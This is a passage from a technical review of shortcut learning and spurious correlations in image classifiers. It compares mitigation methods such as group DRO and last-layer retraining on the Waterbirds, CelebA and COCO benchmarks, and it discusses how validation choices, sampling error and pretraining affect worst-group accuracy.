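| *Spawrious*, one-to-one medium | Liu and colleagues | 63.4% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
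| *Spawrious*, one-to-one hard | Liu and colleagues | 71.1% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

Upweighting brought most of the improvement in every row. Group DRO was ahead by 3 to 6 points in the 2019 results, but the two methods were about equal in the 2025 results. Wu and colleagues reported a larger gap on Waterbirds, with 76.2% for upweighting and 90.6% for group DRO. Results for upweighting on the same data vary by 13 points across studies, which suggests that some baselines get less tuning than others.

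DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, reached 90.7% on Waterbirds in Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 experiments, compared with 82.2% for group DRO. AutoBackSwap scored about 2 points higher than DFR, a small gain for a method that needs a segmentation network and an image generator.

Upweighting a small group depends on keeping the network from memorizing the training images. If each group supplies a quarter of the draws, the network sees each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times in 4,795 draws. Once it has fitted every image, its losses are all close to zero, so multiplying them by larger weights changes little. Group DRO has the same problem. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence on CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters,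 which stopped the networks from fitting every image, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

Even with a strong penalty, the group DRO network for Waterbirds generalized less well to new images from small groups. Its accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This term is about eight times larger for a group of 56 images than for one of 3,498, so training concentrates on the smaller group for longer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

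Balancing can also fail when the training groups are already the same size. This is the case in the many-to-many versions of *Spawrious*, where Liu and colleagues list identical results for upweighting and ordinary training.

### From 95% to 100%

At a correlation level of 95%, 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images contradict the rule "water means waterbird". At 100%, none do. Two recent studies made this change in slightly different ways. Liu and colleagues used a version with 1,101 waterbirds on water and 3,694 landbirds on land, which keeps the total at 4,795. Roder and Schweighofer deleted the 240 minority images and trained on the other 4,555. Both studies tested on all four groups, with these worst-group accuracies:

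| Method | Liu and colleagues, 95% | Liu and colleagues, 100% | Roder and Schweighofer, 95% | Roder and Schweighofer, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Upweighting | 89.3% | 56.4% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% | – | – |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% | – | – |
| AutoBackSwap | – | – | 93.0% | 92.2% |

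Removing 5% of the images reversed the ranking. DFR was the best method in the first column and second to AutoBackSwap in the third, but at 100% it was barely better than ordinary training in one study and much worse in the other. The two methods that still performed well at 100%, SupER and AutoBackSwap, come from the studies that report these results.

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested an ordinary network on images with the backgrounds removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% with birds from the 95% version and 83.0% with birds from the 100% version. Differences between the two sets of birds therefore explain little of the 18-point drop in ordinary training.

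At 100% correlation, only two groups remain, one for each class, so upweighting groups is the same as balancing classes. This can't weaken the link between bird and background, yet it scored 10 points higher than ordinary training. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from the shortage of waterbirds rather than from the background. The 10-point difference is a rough estimate, because ordinary training varied by almost 7 points between runs.

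The mitigation methods fail at 100% because the training data no longer determine which task the network should learn. In a thought experiment by Liu and colleagues, the training set contains only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. If someone redefines the task as recognizing backgrounds, the bird becomes the spurious attribute, but every image and label stays the same.

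If a rule can use only the type of bird and the type of background, four rules fit such a dataset perfectly:

| Answer "waterbird" when | Errors in training at 100% | Errors in training at 95% | Accuracy with four equal test groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bird is a waterbird | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| the background is water | 0 | 240 | 50% |
| both are true | 0 | 56 | 75% |
| either is true | 0 | 184 | 75% |

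At 95%, the first rule makes fewer errors than the others, although a network can also follow the background and memorize the exceptions. At 100%, all four rules have the same loss, even if either group is given more weight. Which rule a network learns then depends on its design, its pretraining and which features are easiest for it to learn. Networks with ordinary training scored 33% and 46% on the worst group. A rule based only on the background would score zero there, so these networks must have learned something about birds, probably helped by their pretraining on other photographs.

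Liu and colleagues also analyse a linear model with two features, only one of which determines the label. The features have correlation ρ in the training data and are uncorrelated in the test data. If they have the same number of dimensions and the same variance in both sets, fitting the model with both features gives an expected excess error 2/(1 − ρ²) times as large as fitting it with only the feature that determines the label. This factor is about 11 at ρ = 0.9 and 101 at ρ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The formula applies to linear regression rather than deep networks, but it shows why small increases in correlation matter so much when ρ is already close to 1.

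Methods that find minority images through a network's mistakes have a related problem. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, consider a network that follows the attribute except on a small share ε of images. At correlation level ρ, minority images make up this share of its mistakes:

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority images make up 72% of the mistakes, so the mistakes are a good way to identify the minority groups. At ρ = 1 this share is zero because there are no minority images.

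The methods that did well at 100% used information from outside the training labels. SupER uses CLIP and the prompt "a bird" to steer the network towards the relevant part of the picture. AutoBackSwap learns to separate birds from backgrounds using 287 images in which a person marked the bird. Scores at 100% therefore depend largely on whether a method receives a hint about the intended task, and how good the hint is. This makes them a poor way to compare these methods with ones such as group DRO, which receive no hint.

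The low DFR scores also show why a benchmark should specify each split separately. The standard Waterbirds validation set includes both missing groups, but scores of 15% and 48% suggest that both studies retrained the last layer on data without them.

### What a balanced validation set gives away

Researchers usually set aside a random part of the training data for validation. For Waterbirds, a validation set made this way would have had only about 14 images of waterbirds on land, instead of 133. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely and to compare training methods with stable settings. They warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

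Balancing also helps methods that never see a group label. In the example of dogs and sofas, the classifier that used both clues averaged 97% accuracy on the training mix, and the one that used only the animal averaged 95%. On balanced data, the first scored 79.5% and the second still scored 95%. A researcher choosing by average accuracy would therefore pick the animal-only classifier only if the data were balanced. The researcher needs no group labels to compute these averages, but someone needed them to build the balanced set.

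A claim that a method uses "no group labels" can therefore mean several things:

| Where group information enters | Examples |
|---|---|
| Training and model selection | Group DRO |
| Retraining the last layer | DFR |
| Model selection only | JTT in its usual form, SupER |
| Only through the mix of the validation set | Any method selected by plain accuracy on balanced data |
| Nowhere | SAGE, neural classification trees |

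SupER needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues stop training at the point where worst-group validation accuracy is highest. They say they do this only for a fair comparison with earlier work. At the 100% level, half of the Waterbirds validation images show combinations missing from training, so the stopping point depends on groups the network never trained on. For *Spawrious*, they took the validation images from the test groups.

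CelebA shows how much these labels can be worth, since its validation set isn't balanced. Luo and colleagues list results for JTT and for Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that network finds hard:

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Validation group labels | No group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |

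Ordinary training reached 44.6% in the same comparison, so without validation labels both methods did worse than no mitigation. Researchers used the labels only to choose among trained models, not to train them, but this raised scores by 40 to 50 points. Luo and colleagues report the same average accuracy for each method with and without the labels, 88.0% for JTT and 85.1% for LfF. Models selected in different ways would rarely match so exactly, so at least one average in each pair may be wrong.

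Mitigation methods seem to depend more than ordinary training on which validation metric is used to select the model. When Sagawa and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 41.1% to 47.8% for ordinary training and from 41.1% to 88.9% for group DRO. Selection alone doesn't explain the gain, because the search also included stronger penalties and the adjustment for group size. But someone selecting by average accuracy would have had little reason to choose the model with the higher worst-group accuracy, because its average accuracy was about 2 points lower.

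Roder and Schweighofer selected nearly all their models by plain validation accuracy, to avoid using information about the attribute. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat ordinary training by 7 points, compared with 28 points in the search by Sagawa and colleagues. The gap was smaller because ordinary training did better than in the older study and group DRO did worse. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the use of data augmentation, so the selection criterion may explain only part of the change.

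Inferred groups are a possible compromise. The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues send each training image to an "easy" branch if the network classified it correctly and to a "hard" branch if it didn't, and can split the branches again in later rounds. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. To choose the tree's depth, Garg and colleagues sort the validation images by the branch the network predicts for them and take the lowest accuracy in any branch. They report that this figure closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks.

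Branch accuracy and worst-group accuracy measure different things. Each branch contains images that the network assigned to one class, and its accuracy is the share of those images that really belong to that class. Worst-group accuracy is the share of images classified correctly in the real group where the network does worst. The close match between the two on five benchmarks is encouraging, but they may not match on a new dataset.

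SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses inferred groups differently. It clusters the training images by their features, generates the same number of new images for each group of similar clusters, and retrains the last layer on the new images. It reached 85.7% on CelebA, close to the 88.3% that DFR reached with real group labels. SAGE also adds generated images to the training set, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the inferred groups alone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters may reflect pose or lighting rather than the spurious attribute.

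### How much of a score is luck

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n images, the measured accuracy will fall within about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95% of samples. At a true accuracy of 85%, this gives:

| Group | Images | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small dogs outdoors, SpuCo Dogs validation | 25 | ±14 points |
| Cats with shelves, MetaShift validation | 34 | ±12 points |
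| Waterbirds on land, Waterbirds validation | 133 | ±6 points |
| Blond men, CelebA test | about 180 | ±5 points |
| Waterbirds on land, Waterbirds test | 642 | ±3 points |
| Landbirds on water, Waterbirds test | 2,255 | ±1.5 points |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many images. When choosing the depth of their trees, Garg and colleagues accept a deeper tree if its score is below the best so far by no more than the margin of error for the worst branch. For a branch with 133 images and a best score of 85%, that margin is about 6 percentage points.

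The margins apply to one model's score. Two models tested on the same photographs often fail on the same ones, so the difference between their scores is usually more certain than the separate margins suggest. Suppose one model classifies 13 more of the 642 waterbirds on land correctly than another, a lead of 2 points. If they disagree on only 40 photographs, the standard error of the lead is about 1 point, compared with almost 2 if each model were tested on a separate sample of 642 photographs.

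The number after a "±" sign or in brackets also means different things in different papers. Sagawa and colleagues report the sampling error of a single model, calculated from the number of test images. Roder and Schweighofer report the variation across repeated training runs. The runs all use the same test images, so their results can be close even when the test set happens to be unusually easy or hard.

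Worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of four groups, with 133 images per group. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will on average be about one standard error below 85%, or about 82%. With 36 groups of the same size, it would be about 78%.

The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy is small when one group is far worse than the others, because that group will almost always score lowest. The bias is largest when a model does equally well on every group, which is the goal of mitigation, so the metric slightly understates the benefit of successful methods. On the Waterbirds test set, a model with 90% accuracy in every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 89% on average.

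Picking the run with the best score out of many biases that score upward. If ten models are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and with 100 models it will be about 2.5 standard errors too high. With 133 images and a true accuracy of 85%, these biases are about 5 and 8 percentage points. The actual bias is smaller because models tested on the same images have correlated errors. A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen model, but that model may still have been chosen because of measurement error.

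A method with more settings to tune is more likely to score well on the validation set by chance. Sagawa and colleagues limited this advantage by testing their group-size adjustment at only one penalty strength. They still tried eight combinations of settings for group DRO on Waterbirds, compared with three for ordinary training, and could also choose when to stop training for each combination.

Researchers can also collectively overfit a benchmark by keeping the methods that do well on its public test set. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for Waterbirds because several methods beat their network trained without backgrounds, which scored 85.6% and was meant as a ceiling. A simpler explanation is that this network still trained on 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Upweighting, group DRO and DFR correct this class imbalance as well as the link with the background, so they could pass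 the ceiling without overfitting the benchmark.

### Which average to report

A balanced test set also changes what "average accuracy" means. For an invented model with these accuracies on the four Waterbirds groups, three reasonable averages give quite different results:

| Group | Accuracy | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbird, water | 85% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
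| Waterbird, land | 62% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird, water | 96% | 22.0% | 11.1% |

The average is 97.4% when groups are weighted by their shares of the training data, 89.1% over all test images, and 85.5% when every group has equal weight.

Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. This matches the meaning of average accuracy in an ordinary benchmark and shows how much accuracy a mitigation method loses on the most common kinds of image. But waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the training images, so raising accuracy on them from 62% to 92% would raise the average by only about a third of a percentage point.

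The choice of average can determine whether robust methods appear to reduce overall accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data and found that average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with upweighting and 93.5% with group DRO. Liu and colleagues, whose averages appear not to use these weights, report a rise from 90.7% with ordinary training to 94.5% with upweighting and 93.2% with group DRO. These results are compatible because balanced methods lose a little accuracy on the common groups and gain a lot on the rare ones, and the two averages weight those groups differently.

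Roder and Schweighofer report plain test accuracy instead of weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, because the groups in their training and test sets often differ. A group missing from training would have a weight of zero. On Waterbirds without minority groups in training, a classifier that used only the background would then have a weighted average accuracy of 100%.

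## When a model learns the correlated cue

The correlation level alone does not determine whether a network will learn a shortcut, even when the benchmark's builder sets it exactly. At 97.5% correlation, networks relied little on the second object in 5 of the 13 COCO pairs. According to theory and controlled tests, such differences depend mainly on how easily a network learns the cue compared with the intended feature, such as the animal's shape. Training length, network size and earlier training on other images also matter.

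### When every cue predicts the label

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made every cue equally predictive. Their training images were simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to get the label right. They then tested networks on all the other combinations, where a network's answers showed which cue it had followed.

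In a study by Scimeca and colleagues, all three kinds of network followed colour almost all the time. For two of them, accuracy on the other cues was about 33%, which is chance with three labels. The ranking of the cues hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights, and without colour, networks used size instead. Scimeca and colleagues explain that far more settings of a network's weights use colour than use shape, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses colour. They link the number of such settings to how short a description the cue needs.

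A network can learn a simple cue even when a more complex one predicts the label better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made artificial data with 50 features. A single threshold on the first feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 features predicted it perfectly, but only through a rule with several thresholds, because the two classes alternated across seven bands. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy using only the first feature. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%, which shows that they could learn the harder rule.

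In one benchmark, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. The digit 0 always appears with a car, and the digit 1 with a truck. Four networks, including ResNet-50, classified every image correctly using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs didn't change their answers. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs could also be used to tell the classes apart.

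### Varying both properties at once

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label. With two equally common classes and two equally common attribute values, it is the same as the correlation level. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. Their main experiment varied each separately:

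1. For every example, they drew one number for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the first matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the second matched it less often or equally often.
2. They spread each number over 100 inputs in a random pattern and multiplied the shortcut's pattern by a chosen factor, which made it more available.
3. They trained a network on 3,200 examples and tested it on 900 that covered all combinations of the two numbers evenly.
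4. They scored the network's reliance from −1 (only the intended feature) to +1 (only the shortcut) and subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier. The difference is the "shortcut bias".

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, the bias persisted even when the shortcut was the less predictive feature. At a predictivity of 85% and an amplification of 64, deeper networks were more biased. In a separate test, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones.

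A network can have a positive bias without relying mainly on the shortcut. At a predictivity of 85%, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance score is about −0.67. A bias of 0.53, which Hermann and colleagues report for one example network, would raise the score to −0.14, meaning the network would use the two features about equally.

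Hermann and colleagues found that, on images containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. Fatima and colleagues similarly found that networks depend more on the background when the pasted object is small. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds images, fixing the predictivity of the bird at 99% and varying that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again.

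In their theory of a wide two-layer network, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so amplifying the 85% feature by a factor of 1.24 would be enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The derivation uses several approximations, and this figure shouldn't be taken as a prediction for a ResNet.

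Availability is harder to define than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that researchers disagree on what makes a feature "simple". Their definitions include the number of linear pieces in a rule, the length of its description and how well a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. Explaining a network's use of a cue by the cue's availability is also circular if the only evidence of availability is that networks use it. The experiments that shrink or recolour the background avoid this because they change the picture first and then test how the network responds.

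A cue's availability may not be fully separable from its correlation with the label either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose when its correlation with the label was strengthened. A benchmark builder therefore can't yet look up availability as a fixed number to predict whether a pairing will produce a shortcut.

### When the intended feature would be enough

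A model can learn a shortcut even when the intended feature is neither noisy nor complicated. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this with linear classifiers on tasks where the intended feature separates the classes perfectly and the cue doesn't.

Their simplest dataset has four kinds of points, like the four groups of cats and dogs. The first feature, x₁, is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second, x₂, is +1 with a sofa and −1 without one. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "dog" if the result is positive. It would classify every point correctly if it ignored the sofa, with w₂ = 0 and any positive w₁.

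Training starts with both weights at zero. Every image pushes w₁ up, because the animal always matches the label. At a correlation level of 95%, 95% of the images push w₂ up and 5% push it down, for a net push of 0.90. After the first small step, the sofa therefore has 90% as much weight as the animal. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse and a correlation level of p, the weights after training time t are:

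w₁ = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w₂ = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

For p = 0.95, this gives:

| Training time | Animal weight w₁ | Sofa weight w₂ | w₂ / w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The classifier labels every training image correctly throughout training, so no errors occur to correct the sofa weight. The weight updates shrink as the fit improves, and the ratio falls extremely slowly. The sofa weight can cause errors when the animal is hard to see. Suppose a half-hidden dog gives x₁ = 0.3 and there is no sofa. The classifier labels the dog a cat at time 100 but labels it correctly at time 1,000. With p = 0.5, w₂ would be zero from the start.

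In this example, the same 95% correlation can have different effects depending on the sofa's size and brightness. If a large, bright sofa gives x₂ = ±2 instead of ±1, it contributes 3.6 times as much as the animal to the score after the first step, while a small sofa that gives ±0.5 contributes only 0.23 times as much. Longer training gradually corrects the imbalance in a linear model, which may be why Hermann and colleagues found little bias in theirs.

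To check this mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started from a balanced set of images and copied the ones that followed the pairing until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. The copies added no new pictures, so only the proportions changed. Networks trained on the copied set relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

A second mechanism remains even after unlimited training. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still scores every image at least 1 on the correct side. In the four-group example, that classifier ignores the sofa. But larger groups tend to contain more unusual and difficult images, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifying more images does require larger weights. Suppose the hardest images in the two majority groups have x₁ = ±0.5, while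 those in the minority groups still have ±1:

| Classifier | w₁ | w₂ | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Animal and sofa | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.89 |

Both models classify every image correctly with the required score of 1. The second has smaller weights because the sofa helps with the difficult majority images, so training moves towards the second model. The variety of images within each group can therefore matter as well as the number.

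Recent theory extends these results beyond linear classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) considers a label that depends on whether two inputs agree, which no linear rule can capture. A two-layer network can learn this rule from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs, but that many examples is not enough when the data also contain a linear spurious cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for another simplified network that the part tied to the spurious cue grows faster early in training when the cue is frequent and strong enough relative to the intended feature.

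The training algorithm can also affect which features a network learns. On artificial data with a complex intended feature and a simple cue, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight. Networks trained with Adam had higher test accuracy and encoded more of the intended feature and less of the cue. However, Shah and colleagues found that networks used only the simplest feature when trained with any of several optimizers, so switching to Adam doesn't always solve the problem.

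### Larger networks and memorized exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on the minority images, where the shortcut fails, when training put extra weight on the small groups. On CelebA, the narrowest network they tried reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit every training image scored below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, they varied the size of a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, and the best small model reached 73.4% and the best large one 57.6%. Without the extra weight on small groups, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

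Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization. A large model can use the cue for the majority and memorize the minority images, where the cue fails. A small model can't memorize those heavily weighted images, so it must find a rule that also works for them.

The simulation has 3,000 training examples, 300 of them in minority groups, where the cue doesn't match the class. Each example has 100 very noisy measurements of the intended feature and 100 much cleaner measurements of the cue. Averaging the noisy measurements gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, or 476. A model that uses the intended feature has to memorize roughly those 476, while one that uses the cue has to memorize only the 300 minority examples. Large models had a worst-group accuracy of about 45%, compared with 71.5% for the best small one. If half of the examples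 were mismatched, a model that uses the cue would have to memorize 1,500. In the balanced version of the simulation, larger models did do better on the worst group.

By this argument, discarding majority images should also help large models, because a model that uses the intended feature then has fewer difficult images to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about 10 points above the best small network trained on all the images.

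*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the trade-off between rules and exceptions in terms of data compression. In this theory, a model favors the solution with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Suppose the intended rule is perfect but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a cue that is right 95% of the time. The cue leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 35,000 images. That threshold is about 14,000 images if the cue is right 80% of the time and about 124,000 at 99%, while at 100% the cue's description is always shorter.

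The bit counts in this example are invented, but Marty and colleagues report that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark changed features in the order the theory predicts. If this holds more widely, the effect of a given correlation level depends on the size of the training set. A model trained on 2,000 images could learn a shortcut that it would not learn from 200,000 images in the same proportions.

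### Retraining only the last layer

A network that answers from the cue may still have learned the intended feature. The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce an answer. Low worst-group accuracy can come from missing features or from bad weights in the last layer.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities. They first trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it both on the usual images and on birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

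| Training images | Usual test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first column varies by more than 50 points across correlation levels, and the second by about one point. Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognize the birds once the background was removed.

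The last row suggests that the score can reflect more than shortcut learning. The network in that row trained on images without scenery, so it could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds from them. It still scored about the same on the usual test images as the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery was apparently enough to cause errors.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR, their method of retraining the last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The earlier layers didn't change, so they must already have contained the information needed to recognize birds and hair colour.

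The researchers found a similar result in networks trained from scratch, where pretraining could not have supplied that information. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a second picture. At a correlation level of 100%, the networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still recover the intended label with high accuracy. The exception was the hardest combination, cars and trucks at a correlation level of 100%, though a new last layer worked well for them at 99%.

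Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the harder feature therefore describes the networks' predictions, but in many cases their early layers still encode that feature.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to mitigation methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% with ordinary training and 90.0% with group DRO. On all of the paper's datasets, no mitigation method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both models had retrained last layers. These methods seem to help mostly by better weighting features that ordinary training also learns.

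Worst-group accuracy therefore measures how a network uses its features, not whether it learned the intended one. The errors are just as bad in deployment either way, but the distinction affects the choice of remedy. A network with good features needs only a small balanced dataset and a few minutes of training.

Some biases also lie deeper than the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture instead of shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0% on pictures where shape and texture conflict. Training the whole network on the altered images gave a share of 81.4%.

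### What the network learned before the benchmark

Most results on Waterbirds and CelebA come from networks already trained on ImageNet. The benchmark's builder chooses only the images for the second stage of training, called fine-tuning, so a score also depends on the ImageNet images.

Better pretraining can raise the score on the same benchmark. Izmailov and colleagues report that the choice of pretraining strongly affects how well a new last layer can recover the intended feature. With ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining, ConvNeXt, a more recent pretrained network, reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, while ResNet-50 reached 91.1% on Waterbirds. These results also limit the conclusion about model size. Large networks did badly when they had to fit reweighted data exactly, but a strong pretrained network with a rebalanced last layer did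 better than any earlier method.

Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts that the benchmark doesn't contain. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a linear classifier. Fine-tuning changes the classifier's weights only in directions that appear in the new images. If pretraining gave it a large weight on people and the new images never show a person, fine-tuning leaves that weight unchanged.

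One experiment tested whether a learned correlation survives fine-tuning, using cats and dogs from COCO. The network was first trained on images in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned on images without people. It was still much more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present, whether fine-tuning had updated only the last layer or the whole network. Someone who examined only the second dataset would find no correlation between dogs and people, because it contained no people.

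Balancing the second dataset helps more when more of the network can change. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog images, then added it at random to images of every class in the second dataset. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the learned link between the square and dogs, but retraining only the last layer didn't remove it completely. In a test with faces, a network that had learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young" kept some of that association even with a new last layer trained on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

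Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also find that fine-tuned networks can inherit spurious correlations, but they are more optimistic because fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct the problem, often with little loss of accuracy. The two studies are compatible if the new data include examples that contradict the old link between cue and class, and if the whole network can adapt. Waterbirds meets the first condition for water and land backgrounds, but not for cues that its builders never considered.

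A balanced test set can also fail to reveal these inherited cues. Salman and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet reacted to a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no fence or tennis ball class. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not. The difference appeared only when the researchers added the patterns to the CIFAR-10 test images.

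Training from scratch would give the builder control over everything the network sees, but it can change what the benchmark measures. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds without pretraining, and the class imbalance, with landbirds in the large majority, became a second shortcut alongside the background. With fewer than 5,000 training images and no earlier training on birds, a network can lower its loss a good deal by predicting "landbird" more often.

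## Shortcuts found in models trained on uncontrolled data

In the benchmarks described so far, researchers chose a cue and then tested whether networks used it. Most networks learn from data that nobody controlled this way, so researchers have to search for the cues a trained network uses. They can hide an object and see whether the network's answer changes, compare accuracy on photographs with and without the object, or show the network the suspected cue by itself.

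### Tennis rackets and people

Plumb and colleagues fine-tuned a network on the whole of COCO, keeping its natural proportions instead of the fixed ones in their object-pair benchmark. The network detected the racket in 86.6% of tennis racket photographs with people, but in only 41.2% of those without. Covering the people with grey boxes in photographs that had both changed the network's prediction about the racket 63% of the time.

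Explanations of single images can fail to reveal a shortcut. For one photograph, a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an answer, suggested that the network was not using the player to detect the racket. Yet the network stopped detecting the racket when the researchers removed the player, and still reported a racket when they removed the racket instead.

About 99% of COCO's racket photographs include a person, but so do 54% of all its photographs, and only 3% contain a racket. A photograph with people therefore has about a 5% chance of containing a racket, while one without people has almost none. A person's absence is much stronger evidence against a racket than a person's presence is for one, which may be why the network misses many rackets in photographs without people but rarely reports a racket just because a person is there.

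The phi coefficient for rackets and people is only about 0.16, compared with 0.90 in the controlled training sets at p = 0.95. In those sets, each object appears in half of the images, so the presence of either is good evidence for the other. This makes them a poor model of cases like rackets and people, where a rare object usually appears with a very common one.

Plumb and colleagues then hid objects in about 2,700 pairs, all those with at least 25 training photographs containing both. In 29 pairs, about 1%, hiding the second object changed the answer about the first at least 40% of the time. These are some of the 29:

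| Object to detect | Hidden object | Share of all images with the hidden object | Share of the first object's images with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
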